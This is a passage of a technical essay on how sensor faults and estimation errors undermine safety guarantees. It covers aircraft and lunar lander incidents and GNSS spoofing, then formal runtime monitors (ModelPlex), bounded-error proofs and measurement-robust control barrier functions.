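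A formal proof might have exposed this gap. The filter is ordinary software, and an attempt to prove that one faulty unit can never move the computed angle by more than a few degrees would have failed at step 4. But someone would first have had to state that property and allow for repeated spikes, which the ATSB found Airbus's design and testing had not fully considered. Testing alone was unlikely to find the problem, since this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate was within the limit the certification rules set for an event of this severity. According to the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that wrong data from any one unit does not affect it.

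### Lufthansa 1829: the two that agreed

Airbus knew that the A330 filter had another weakness. If two sensors went wrong together by a similar amount, the computers would reject the correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus had considered such a double failure "extremely improbable". One happened on 5 November 2014 on a different Airbus type, an A321 flying as Lufthansa 1829 from Bilbao with 109 people on board.

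The A321 also has stall protection. In manual flight, it activates when the measured angle of attack exceeds a limit that Airbus calls AlphaProt. The pilot's sidestick then commands an angle of attack, up to a set maximum, instead of controlling pitch in the normal way. Both the limit and the maximum fall as Mach number rises.

According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), the vanes of sensors 1 and 2 froze in place about eight minutes after take-off, at roughly 19,500 feet and −35 °C. From then on, the flight recorder recorded constant angles of 4.2° and 4.6°. Sensor 3 continued to work, and the true angle was lower than the frozen readings.

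At first the frozen vanes did no harm, because their reading of 4.5° was below the limit. But the limit fell as the aircraft gained speed. The commander noticed the warning band on the speed display rising unusually fast, and the co-pilot reduced the rate of climb so that the aircraft could accelerate. That is a sensible reaction to flying too slowly, but here the extra speed lowered the limit further. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 0803:52, the aircraft was at Mach 0.675 and the limit had fallen to 4.2°. The measured angle was 0.3° above the limit, so the computers immediately pushed the nose down.

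The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose still sank to 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet. The aircraft had lost roughly 4,000 feet, and nobody was hurt.

Sensor 3 could not have prevented the descent. As long as sensors 1 and 2 were available, the computers used only those two in their calculations and kept the third for comparison. They rejected any sensor that differed too much from the mean of all three. When two sensors agree, the third is always about twice as far from that mean as they are, so the computers reject it first. They rejected sensor 3 at 0804:54, a minute after the descent had begun.

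The rejection made the fault harder to diagnose. A failure message pointed to sensor 3, and the crew, in contact with technicians on the ground, first switched off air data unit 3, which had the correct reading. This changed nothing, and they switched it back on. Meanwhile, the pilots had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. After looking at the three angles, the technicians suggested at 0852 that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. Seven minutes later the crew switched off unit 2. With two units gone, the computers changed to a control mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

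Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. If the same cold air can stop two sensors, multiplying their individual failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail. The manufacturer later examined the sensors in the BFU's presence and found no contamination, damage or defect that could explain the blockage. Six years earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, water that had entered two angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 during a rinse froze in flight, and the aircraft crashed near Perpignan, killing seven people.

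Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded within five weeks. Airbus warned that if two or three vanes freeze at the same angle, even pulling the stick fully back may not stop the nose from dropping. EASA mandated a new emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three air data units. This disables the protection without restoring a correct state. Both organisations issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340.

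### The 737 MAX: one vane at a time

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack in manual flight with the flaps up. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had a vane on each side to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, depending on which of the two flight control computers was in charge. The computers alternated between flights.

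On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a repaired left sensor that read 21° too high. The installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped it by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, and landed in Jakarta. Their report did not mention that they had needed to cut the power.

The following morning the aircraft took off again as Lion Air flight 610, with the same sensor. During the last six and a half minutes of the flight, MCAS activated more than twenty times. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after each correction, and it did because the sensor reading stayed too high. The designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to fully rebalance the aircraft each time.

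For several minutes the captain largely managed that. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in less than a minute, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force while the aircraft descended at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

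Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the left vane's value jumped to 74.5° within three-quarters of a second shortly after lift-off, while the right vane's reached at most 15.3°. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic trim began to push the nose down.

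The protection system activated four times, though the third activation did not move the stabiliser. The last activation ran for about five seconds and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 unit. The crew pulled on the columns with a force of up to 110 pounds, but the nose kept dropping. At the end of the recording, the aircraft was flying at 500 knots and descending at more than 33,000 feet per minute. All 157 people on board died.

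On both flights, the aircraft's own systems had evidence of a fault, because two vanes that differ by 21° or 59° cannot both be right. The two readings alone could not show which vane was wrong, but MCAS could have stayed off without that information. The 737 MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when the vanes differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, this alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not.

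Boeing later changed MCAS, according to a company statement quoted in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and activates only if they agree. It activates only once in response to a wrong angle, and the pilots can always override it with the control column. The comparison checks the estimated state, while the other two changes limit the damage when that estimate is wrong. Those two would therefore still help if both vanes froze at the same angle, as they did on the Lufthansa flight.

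### Hakuto-R: the reading that was right

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander because the software rejected a reading that looked odd. The three earlier cases, in which aircraft acted on bad readings, therefore don't show that software should reject every odd reading.

The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander estimated its altitude and corrected the estimate with measurements from an altimeter. A filter rejected any measurement that was too far from the estimate. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter developed a fault (ispace, 2023).

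On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km. On the way to the landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The space writer Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129* that this reading was correct, since the ground had dropped away. But the measured altitude now differed from the estimate by more than the filter allowed, so the software classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on.

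The lander then completed its planned braking almost perfectly, slowing to less than 1 m/s in an upright position. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km ends at about 127 m/s, or roughly 460 km/h. No one was on board, but the lander and its customers' payloads were lost.

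This kind of filter measures how well a reading agrees with the estimate, so it can reject correct readings when the estimate is wrong. Once the lander's filter had rejected the altimeter, the lander no longer had the measurement that could have corrected its error. The Airbus filters likewise excluded a rejected air data unit for the rest of the flight, and permanent exclusion like this is safe only if the first decision was right.

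The threshold also depended on the assumption that no terrain along the route would make the altitude jump that much. ispace said a major factor was that it changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach. A change of terrain could make the filter dangerous even if the software stayed the same. A looser threshold would have accepted the true reading at the crater rim, but it would also have accepted larger errors from a broken altimeter.

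### False terrain warnings from false satellite signals

Faults, ice and unexpected terrain caused the errors described so far. Since 2022, airline crews have also increasingly faced false positions that someone is broadcasting on purpose.

A terrain awareness and warning system is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map and calls out "PULL UP" if a collision is near. The position usually comes from satellite navigation, such as GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, which crews tend to notice quickly because systems stop working. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver keeps working but computes a wrong position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. If that position is close to a mountain, the warning system responds as if the aircraft were there.

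EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (revised 3 July 2026) lists false PULL UP alerts during cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led to rapid, uncoordinated climbs. Pilots carry out the PULL UP command themselves, and they train to obey it immediately because a real warning leaves little time. A sudden climb can bring the aircraft into the path of another, and because PULL UP alerts take priority over traffic alerts, a false one can also override a genuine traffic warning.

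IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists missing "Pull up" calls as well as false ones among the possible effects of interference. A false position over flat land could keep the system from warning about a real mountain ahead.

GPS interference has become more common, according to IATA's flight data programme. Aircraft in the programme lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional and may still rise. Jamming alone can cause a lost signal, so these counts do not measure how often spoofing sets off a terrain warning. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for the programme, and an analysis of terrain warnings related to interference has so far only been proposed.

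The effects can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. EASA warns that a misleading position can appear later in the flight, for instance during the approach, long after the aircraft has left the affected area. The false position can also spread to other systems. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* that bad satellite data can override more robust sensors. An aircraft may then corrupt a sound inertial position, calculated from its own measured motion, by blending it with a false satellite position.

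EASA's current advice is mostly about finding independent evidence of the true state. Crews should compare their position with ground-based radio beacons where possible, and satellite time with other clocks. Before flying into an affected area, airlines should make sure that the backup for a failed system does not depend on satellite navigation. Manufacturers should assess what happens when interference disturbs several systems at once. EASA (2026) said that the revised advice drew on the first results of a joint task force with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The recommendations are not mandatory because EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive.

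The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) went further and advised pilots to switch off the terrain system's look-ahead function at cruise altitude, if their approved procedures allow it. No mountain on Earth reaches 30,000 feet, so above that height a crew can tell that a terrain warning is false without knowing where the aircraft is. Close to the ground, the crew can't rule out terrain this way and needs both the warning and a correct position.

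| Case | What went wrong | Premise that turned out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Transient spike | A short error from one sensor is over after 1.2 seconds |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Agreeing wrong sensors | Two sensors that agree are right |
| 737 MAX crashes | Single source | The one vane in use is right |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1 | Correct sensor rejected | A reading far from the estimate means a faulty sensor |
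| False terrain warnings | Deceptive signal | A signal that looks valid comes from a satellite |

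## How can a formal proof be extended from sensor readings to the true state?

While a machine is running, software can test the dynamics premise, that the plant moves as the model describes, by checking whether the model could have produced successive measurements. If designers derive this check from the safety proof, they can state exactly what a passed check implies. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed the method first for sensors that report exact values and later for sensors with a bounded error.

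### Checking a machine against its model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain the method in *ModelPlex* with a water tank that must never overflow. The tank can hold m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and runs again after at most ε seconds. It may choose any inflow from −1, which drains the tank, to (m − x)/ε, which would fill the tank in exactly ε seconds. Every run of this model provably keeps the level between 0 and m.

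A real tank may behave differently, for instance because a valve leaks. An alarm that goes off when the level exceeds m would come too late, since the tank would already have overflowed. An alarm that goes off when the invariant fails would also come too late, because the proof covers the controller only in states where the invariant holds. For the tank, the invariant is the same as the safety condition.

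A ModelPlex monitor therefore looks at two successive states and checks whether some run of the model leads from one to the other. For the tank, this check consists of a few conditions, in which a plus sign marks values from the later state and t⁺ is the time that has passed:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and contains 9, and its controller runs every 2 seconds. The inflow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.5 and the level one second later is 9.8 litres instead of 9.5, the check fails while there is still room in the tank.

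The designers prove offline that every run of the model is safe, and the monitor checks online whether the change from each state to the next is a run of the model. If the tank starts at a safe level and every change passes, the changes join into a single run of the model, so the level is safe at every check.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the conditions from the logical statement that some run of the model connects the old state to the new one. It applies proof rules to this statement until only arithmetic remains. A computer can evaluate the resulting formula in time proportional to its length, and the formula needs no separate verification because each step of the derivation is a proof step.

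ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A **controller monitor** checks a command before it reaches the actuator, so it works as a gate.
- A **model monitor** checks afterwards whether the plant moved as the model predicts.
- A **prediction monitor** checks a command against a plant that may deviate from the model by up to a stated amount during the next ε seconds.

The prediction monitor is necessary because software can discard a bad command but cannot undo a physical movement. By the time a model monitor detects a deviation, the plant may already be in danger. The prediction monitor keeps the plant far enough from danger to stay safe through one cycle of deviation, provided the deviation stays within the assumed limit.

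In their basic form, these monitors treat sensor readings as the true state. Readings from a noisy sensor would almost never satisfy an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the fallback would be in control most of the time and the monitors would be nearly unusable. The 2016 paper includes a version of the tank whose level sensor may be wrong by a known amount, and a general theory followed two years later.

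### Readings with a bounded error

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) write y for a true value and ŷ for its sensor reading, and assume the two differ by at most Δ. In each cycle of their model, the controller chooses a command based on ŷ, the plant moves for ε seconds from the true y, and the sensor delivers a new reading within Δ of the new y.

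The offline part is contraction safety, a requirement on the controller. If the invariant holds for every value within Δ of the current reading, then after one cycle it must hold for every value within Δ of the next reading, whatever that reading is.

This is stricter than keeping the true value safe. Take the 10-litre tank with a reading of 9 litres, a cycle of 2 seconds and a sensor accurate to within 0.1 litres:

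| What the controller must ensure | Highest permitted inflow (litres per second) |
|---|---|
| The level stays within 10 litres, with an exact sensor | 0.50 |
| The true level stays within 10 litres | 0.45 |
| Every level compatible with the next reading is within 10 litres | 0.35 |

At 0.35 litres per second, a true level of 9.1 rises to 9.8. The next reading may then be 9.9, which is compatible with a true level of 10.0. The extra caution lets the next cycle start from a condition that the software can confirm from the reading alone. The paper leaves open how to design controllers that meet this requirement.

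Online, the monitor only has to check whether some true value near the old reading could have led, under the model, to a true value near the new one. In the tank, the true level was between 8.9 and 9.1 litres and should have risen by 0.7, to between 9.6 and 9.8. The check therefore passes if the new reading is between 9.5 and 9.9.

### "Every" offline, "some" online

The controller's command has to be safe for every possible true value, because the sensor reading does not identify the true one exactly. If the monitor required the new reading to be consistent with every possible earlier value, it would reject normal noise. Every level from 8.9 to 9.1 litres would have to rise to within 0.1 litres of the new reading, which happens only if that reading is exactly 9.7. A reading of 9.68 from a working sensor would trigger the fallback. The monitor can reasonably require only that at least one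 of the possible earlier levels would rise to within 0.1 litres of the new reading.

At first sight this looks too weak to establish safety, since the explanation that the monitor finds may not be what really happened. Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper shows why it is enough. Assume that the controller is contraction-safe and that the invariant holds for every value within Δ of the old reading. The argument then runs as follows:

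1. The check has passed, so the model has a run that starts from some value within Δ of the old reading and produces the new reading.
2. By contraction safety, every such run ends with the invariant true for all values within Δ of the new reading.
3. The sensor is working, so the true value lies within Δ of the new reading.
4. The invariant therefore holds for the true value.

The run that the monitor found in step 1 may be fictitious. For example, it might start from 8.95 litres when the true level was 9.05. The conclusion of step 2 still holds, because it depends only on the new reading, and the fictitious run produces that reading too.

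Only step 3 connects the argument to the physical tank. The steps before it concern the model and two numbers in a computer's memory.

### Slow drift and a memory of past readings

A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift away from the model. Each reading may differ by up to 2Δ from what the model predicts from the previous one, which can add up to 2Δn over n steps. The true values at the start and end may each differ from their readings by up to Δ, so Mitsch and Platzer give 2Δ(n+1) as the possible deviation after n steps.

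The paper's example is an aircraft that can fly straight or enter a circular holding pattern to avoid an intruder. The model assumes that the intruder flies at a constant speed, which the aircraft measures to within 0.1, in the model's units. After ten steps the permitted deviation is 2.2, although the speed in the example is only 0.5. In the illustration, the intruder's speed starts to drift at the sixth step, but the pairwise check fails only at the eighth, when a single jump exceeds 0.2.

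Theorem 4 still holds during the drift because the controller allows for every value near the latest reading. However, the designers lose early warning that the model no longer fits. They also cannot use older readings to narrow down the true value, so the controller must always keep its full margin.

Both problems have the same remedy, which the paper calls a rolling state estimator. It stores two numbers, l and u, such that the true value lies between ŷ + l and ŷ + u. For a constant quantity, each new reading updates them as follows, with a subscript 0 for the previous values:

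l = max(−Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + l₀)  u = min(Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + u₀)

In effect, the estimator keeps only the values that are compatible with all readings so far. If the quantity changes over time, the estimator first shifts the old interval by the change that the model predicts. Suppose the aircraft measures the intruder's speed four times and gets 0.58, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.66:

| Reading | Possible speeds from this reading | Shared with the previous reading | Shared with all readings so far |
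|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | – | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.70 | none |

Each pair of neighbouring readings has speeds in common, so the pairwise check passes every time. But no single speed fits all four readings, because the first three allow a speed of at most 0.55 and the fourth requires at least 0.56. After the fourth reading, l becomes −0.10 and u becomes −0.11, so the lower end of the interval lies above the upper end and the rolling check fails.

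The failure shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. If the intruder flew at a constant 0.55, the last reading was off by 0.11, which exceeds the sensor's error bound. If the sensor error was within the bound, the intruder sped up. Mitsch and Platzer list the ability to distinguish uncertainty in the system's own sensors from an unsafe environment as an advantage of their monitors. This is fair for errors within Δ, which the monitor tolerates, but an error beyond Δ can be indistinguishable from a change in the intruder's speed.

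The rolling check can also become too sensitive, because after many readings the interval may be so narrow that a harmless change of speed empties it. No real aircraft holds its speed perfectly, so the model would have to allow for small changes, and the estimator would have to widen its interval a little at each step. But Theorem 5, the counterpart of Theorem 4 for the rolling check, requires an interval that never widens.

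When a check fails, the fallback takes control. If the controller's command was at fault, the paper proves that the invariant still holds, because the fallback replaces the command before it takes effect. If the plant departed from the model, the theorem guarantees safety only if the fallback takes over when the departure begins, but a monitor that compares measurements detects the departure one cycle later.

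### The assumption that the sensor works

Both theorems assume non-faulty sensors, which Mitsch and Platzer define as those whose readings always stay within Δ of the true value. According to a footnote, sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors, "detects sensor faults and corrects measurement outliers to satisfy this assumption". The paper contains no model of sensor fusion and no proof about it.

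This sentence covers most of what went wrong in the accidents described earlier. The A330's filter and the A321's comparison of three vanes both had this task and failed at it. If software like this supplied the readings, Theorem 4 would still be true, but its assumption would be false when the aircraft needed the guarantee.

The online check can expose some sensor faults. A reading that differs from the model's prediction by more than 2Δ always fails the check, whether the sensor or the plant caused the difference. Readings from a frozen speed sensor on an accelerating car would soon fail too. If the system measures several related quantities, a lasting error in one may conflict with the others. For example, a car's measured distance to a wall may shrink faster than its speed reading would allow.

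A constant offset in a single quantity can pass the checks indefinitely. Suppose the tank's sensor always reads 1 litre too low. As the tank fills, the readings rise at the rate the model predicts, so every check passes. When the tank contains 9.9 litres, the sensor reads 8.9 and the controller may set an inflow of 0.4 litres per second, which fills the tank in a quarter of a second. The check fails only at the end of the 2-second cycle, when the reading is 9.0 instead of the predicted 9.7 and 0.7 litres have already overflowed. A car whose distance sensor always reads 3 m too long has the same problem, because the measured gap closes at the correct rate until the car reaches the obstacle.

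With such an offset, a longer memory can make things worse. Suppose the intruder flies at 0.5 and a faulty sensor returns 0.30, 0.35 and 0.28. All three readings are compatible with speeds from 0.25 to 0.38, so the rolling check passes. The interval has shrunk from a width of 0.20 to 0.13, but it doesn't contain the true speed. A controller that reduces its safety margin as the interval narrows will keep reducing it on the basis of wrong readings.

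A failed check therefore proves that the model, the error bound or both are wrong, but a passed check cannot confirm that either is right. The check is still useful because it sometimes exposes a false error bound. The 2018 paper's stated aim, however, is "an unbroken chain of correctness guarantees", and its chain begins after the sensors.

### What sensor uncertainty adds to the monitor

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five systems, first with exact sensors and then with sensor uncertainty. They measured each monitor's size by counting the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the final formula.

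| System | Operators with exact sensors | Operators with sensor uncertainty | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 19 | 100 | 5 times |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 46 | 169 | 4 times |
| Train control | 74 | 206 | 3 times |
| Road traffic control | 197 | 877 | 4 times |
| Ground robot | 231 | 10,980 | 48 times |

Checking the safety proof and deriving the monitor with sensor uncertainty took about 4 seconds for the water tank, 11 seconds for the train, just under two minutes for road traffic and 32 minutes for the robot. The designers do this once, before the system runs. Each monitor is an arithmetic formula, and a modern processor can easily evaluate even the robot's eleven thousand operations in every control cycle.

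Most of the growth comes from removing the words "there exists" from the condition. The monitor must determine whether a suitable true value exists, but it can't try infinitely many candidates at run time. An algebraic procedure called quantifier elimination therefore rewrites the condition so that it contains only readings and commands. For the robot, this step turned a formula with 513 operators into one with 10,980, and the software meant to simplify the result stopped after two minutes without succeeding. The computation required for quantifier elimination can grow extremely fast with the number of variables, so this method may be impractical for systems much larger than the robot.

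The authors also tested some monitors in simulation, with a new random sensor error at each step. In the water tank, 94% of the steps that the monitor passed actually fitted the model, and the monitor passed 93% of all steps that fitted. For the train, the figures were 100% and 98%. The 6% of passed steps that did not fit the tank model are consistent with Theorem 4, which guarantees a safe water level but not that the monitor will detect every deviation. Independent random errors are the easiest kind for a monitor to handle. The simulations did not include a lasting offset or a frozen sensor, so they tested how the method performs under noise but not the assumption that the sensors work.

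### A robot that allows for its own errors

The ground robot comes from an earlier paper, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which verifies obstacle avoidance when obstacles move unpredictably at up to a known speed V. A robot can't stop others from driving into it, so the paper proves what it calls passive safety, meaning that if a collision happens, the robot was standing still.

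Let v be the robot's speed, A its maximum acceleration, b its braking rate and ε the longest time between control decisions. Before it sets off on a new curve, the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle must exceed

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V))

When V = 0, this is the car's acceleration test written as a distance. The terms with V account for the obstacle's approach during the cycle before the robot can react and while the robot brakes.

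The model lets the robot's measured position differ from its true position by up to Δp, and the required distance increases by Δp to allow for this error. To allow for speed error, the measured speed plus its maximum error Δv replaces v. In both cases the robot's physical motion follows the true values, so the theorems concern real collisions.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s², decides every 0.1 seconds and shares the room with people who walk at up to 1 m/s. It then needs 2.46 m of clearance. A possible position error of 10 cm raises this to 2.56 m. A possible speed error of 0.1 m/s, on its own, raises it from 2.46 m to 2.63 m. The extra clearance for speed error grows with the robot's speed, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and gives the obstacle more time to approach.

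Each of these theorems covers one kind of error and treats other measurements as exact. A real robot has position and speed errors at the same time, so it would need a proof that includes both. The proofs also treat the obstacle's position as exact, although a robot usually knows that less well than its own. A larger margin would solve this, since only the distance between the robot and the obstacle matters.

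The other is whether the robot has stopped. The controller has a separate option for a robot at rest, which sets the acceleration to zero without checking any distance. This option tests the true speed, even in the model with speed error. Mitsch and colleagues justify this by saying that a robot should still be able to detect when it has stopped. That is plausible for a robot with good wheel sensors, but locked wheels can slide on a slope or a slippery floor. If a robot creeps forward at 5 cm/s while its software registers it as stationary, it may neither brake nor check its distance, and it could roll into someone's foot while still following its program.

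The error bounds Δp and Δv can come from a manufacturer's specification or from experiments, and the errors may follow any pattern as long as they never exceed the bounds. According to a footnote in the paper, if the bounds hold only with some probability, safety is also guaranteed only with some probability. This affects many real sensors, since engineers often describe their errors with a bell curve, which sets no maximum error.

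These proofs can also serve as the starting point for the monitors. In the robot model, the robot takes measurements just before each decision, but the monitors require a model in which it takes them at the end of each cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that designers can convert one form into the other without repeating the safety proof.

### Controllers that act on beliefs

In the robot and tank models, the measured value is an ordinary variable, and the designers must remember to use it in decisions and the true value in the physics. Martins and colleagues build this separation into the logic. In their language, a physical process can change only the world, and an operation called learning can change only an agent's beliefs. A controller's decisions can then depend explicitly on those beliefs.

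The logic represents a belief as a set of possible worlds. An agent believes a statement if it is true in all of these worlds, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one. After reading an altimeter accurate to within ε, a pilot discards earlier beliefs about the altitude and considers possible every altitude within ε of the reading. These are the same altitudes that the uncertainty set contains.

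The worked example is the aircraft that wants to descend at 1,000 feet per second for up to T seconds. Write alt for the true altitude and altₐ for the altitude as the pilot perceives it, both in thousands of feet. The pilot may descend only if he or she believes that altₐ > T + ε, and climbs if a lower value is possible. The crucial part of the proof leads from belief to fact:

1. From the altimeter's error bound, the pilot believes that alt > altₐ − ε.
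2. From the condition for descending, the pilot believes that altₐ > T + ε.
3. Together these give the belief that alt > T.
4. This last statement no longer mentions any perceived value. Its truth is the same in all the pilot's possible worlds, so if the pilot believes it, it is true.

From there, an ordinary proof about motion shows that the aircraft stays above the ground.

Although beliefs can be false, step 4 can move from belief to truth because the error bound in step 1 refers to the true altitude. Modeling the pilot as having learned alt > altₐ − ε already assumes a connection between perception and reality. Martins and colleagues state that the pilot reads a "trusted altimeter". If the altimeter is broken, the pilot cannot learn this bound, and they suggest that safety may then have to depend on very cautious actions, such as stopping a car or flying straight and level.

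The paper's proof uses a one-sided error bound, under which the perceived altitude may exceed the true one by at most ε but may be lower by any amount. Taken literally, this means the pilot always considers very low altitudes possible, never believes that a descent is safe, and only ever climbs. The proof is therefore correct but covers no descents. With the two-sided bound that the paper uses elsewhere, and with an error of up to 100 feet and T = 1, the pilot can descend from above 1,200 feet, and the same four steps apply.

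The older logic would be enough for a case this simple. The paper shows how to translate the example by turning the perceived altitude into an ordinary variable. It argues that translation becomes error-prone when a controller distinguishes between what it believes and what it merely considers possible, because some conditions then need the best-case error instead of the worst-case error, and a misplaced plus sign is hard to spot. The belief logic therefore mainly helps designers write down the right condition, and the guarantee still rests on the same error bound.

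A system can sometimes act safely even though some of its beliefs are false. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, describes a car that wants to turn across the path of an oncoming one. It must judge from the other car's colour whether that car is fast or slow, but its sensor confuses red and blue at a distance, so at first it is wrong about the other car's speed. This does no harm because it doesn't have to decide until it has moved one step closer, where the sensor works correctly and the car revises its belief. Rakow shows that an algorithm can determine whether a system with given sensors and possible beliefs can meet its goals in a given world. To use it, the designers have to describe that world in advance, including the distance at which the sensor starts to get colours right.

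## How can a safety filter allow for estimation error?

In the proofs for the water tank and the ground robot, the error bound is part of a test that a command either passes or fails. A safety filter changes a command only as far as safety requires. It solves an inequality for the command in every cycle, so the error bound has to be part of that inequality. Since 2020, control theorists have proposed several ways to include it. Some of them give the same answer when only the distance to a wall is uncertain. They differ more when speed is also uncertain, or when the error affects which way to steer.

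### The barrier condition

In the earlier example from Hobbs and colleagues, an object approaches an obstacle, which here is a wall at position 0. The object's position x₁ is negative in front of the wall, its speed toward the wall is x₂, and the command u lies between −1 (full braking) and 1. The stopping-distance margin is h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂², and it must not fall below 0.

Strictly speaking, h only has to stop falling when it reaches 0. But a rule that applies only at that boundary is of little use to a computer that works in steps, because it can jump straight across. The control barrier function condition therefore limits the fall of h everywhere:

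L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- **L_f h** is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero. Here it is −2x₂, because the object keeps approaching.
- **L_g h** is the amount that one unit of command adds to this rate. Here it is also −2x₂, so braking (a negative u) makes h fall more slowly.
- **α(h)** is the rate at which h may fall. It can be any increasing function that is 0 when h is 0.

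With α(h) = h, as in the earlier filter example, the margin can lose at most 63% of its value per second, so it never reaches 0.

Now suppose the estimate is x̂ = (−1, 1.2), one unit from the wall at speed 1.2. The margin is h = 2 − 1.44 = 0.56, and the condition requires u ≤ −0.77, or 77% of full braking. If the object is really at −0.7, the margin is 1.4 − 1.44 = −0.04, and the condition would require u ≤ −1.02, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Even with full braking, the object hits the wall at speed 0.2.

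If the estimated position may be off by up to 0.3, the filter has to act sooner. Stopping from speed 1.2 takes 0.72 units, so the estimated distance at that speed must be at least 0.72 + 0.3 = 1.02.

### Subtracting a margin at the estimate

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract the most that an error could change it. If the estimate is at most δ away from the true state, the measurement-robust condition is:

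L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) − δ(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ 0

K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the most that L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, respectively, can change per unit of estimation error. A controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the true state in the original safe set as long as the error stays within δ.

When only the position of the object in front of the wall is uncertain, K₁ and K₃ are 0 and K₂ is 2. With δ = 0.3, the filter subtracts 0.6, and full braking satisfies the condition at speed 1.2 from an estimated distance of 1.02, which is the exact answer.

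The method requires more distance than necessary once the speed is uncertain too. Let δ = 0.3 now bound the combined error in position and speed, for an object that never exceeds speed 1.5. The required distance is then 1.86, although checking every possible state shows that 1.22 is enough. Under full braking, the errors in L_f h and L_g h·u cancel exactly, but the formula subtracts the worst case of each separately.

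If δ is too large, no command satisfies the inequality. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, note that some systems have an ordinary barrier function but no measurement-robust one. Designers can also use the condition to specify how accurate the sensors must be. Dean and colleagues used it to work out how much error a learned perception system may have and to guide the collection of its training data. They tested their method on a simulated Segway.

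### A margin that does not depend on the error bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues treat an error in the state as an error in the command. The controller computes a command for x̂ that differs somewhat from the one it would have computed for x, and the plant receives the difference as if the actuator were slightly off. Their robust barrier condition provides a reserve against this:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²

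The designers choose positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. In the wall example, the right-hand side makes the filter brake harder by γ₁ + γ₂‖L_g h‖ than it otherwise would.

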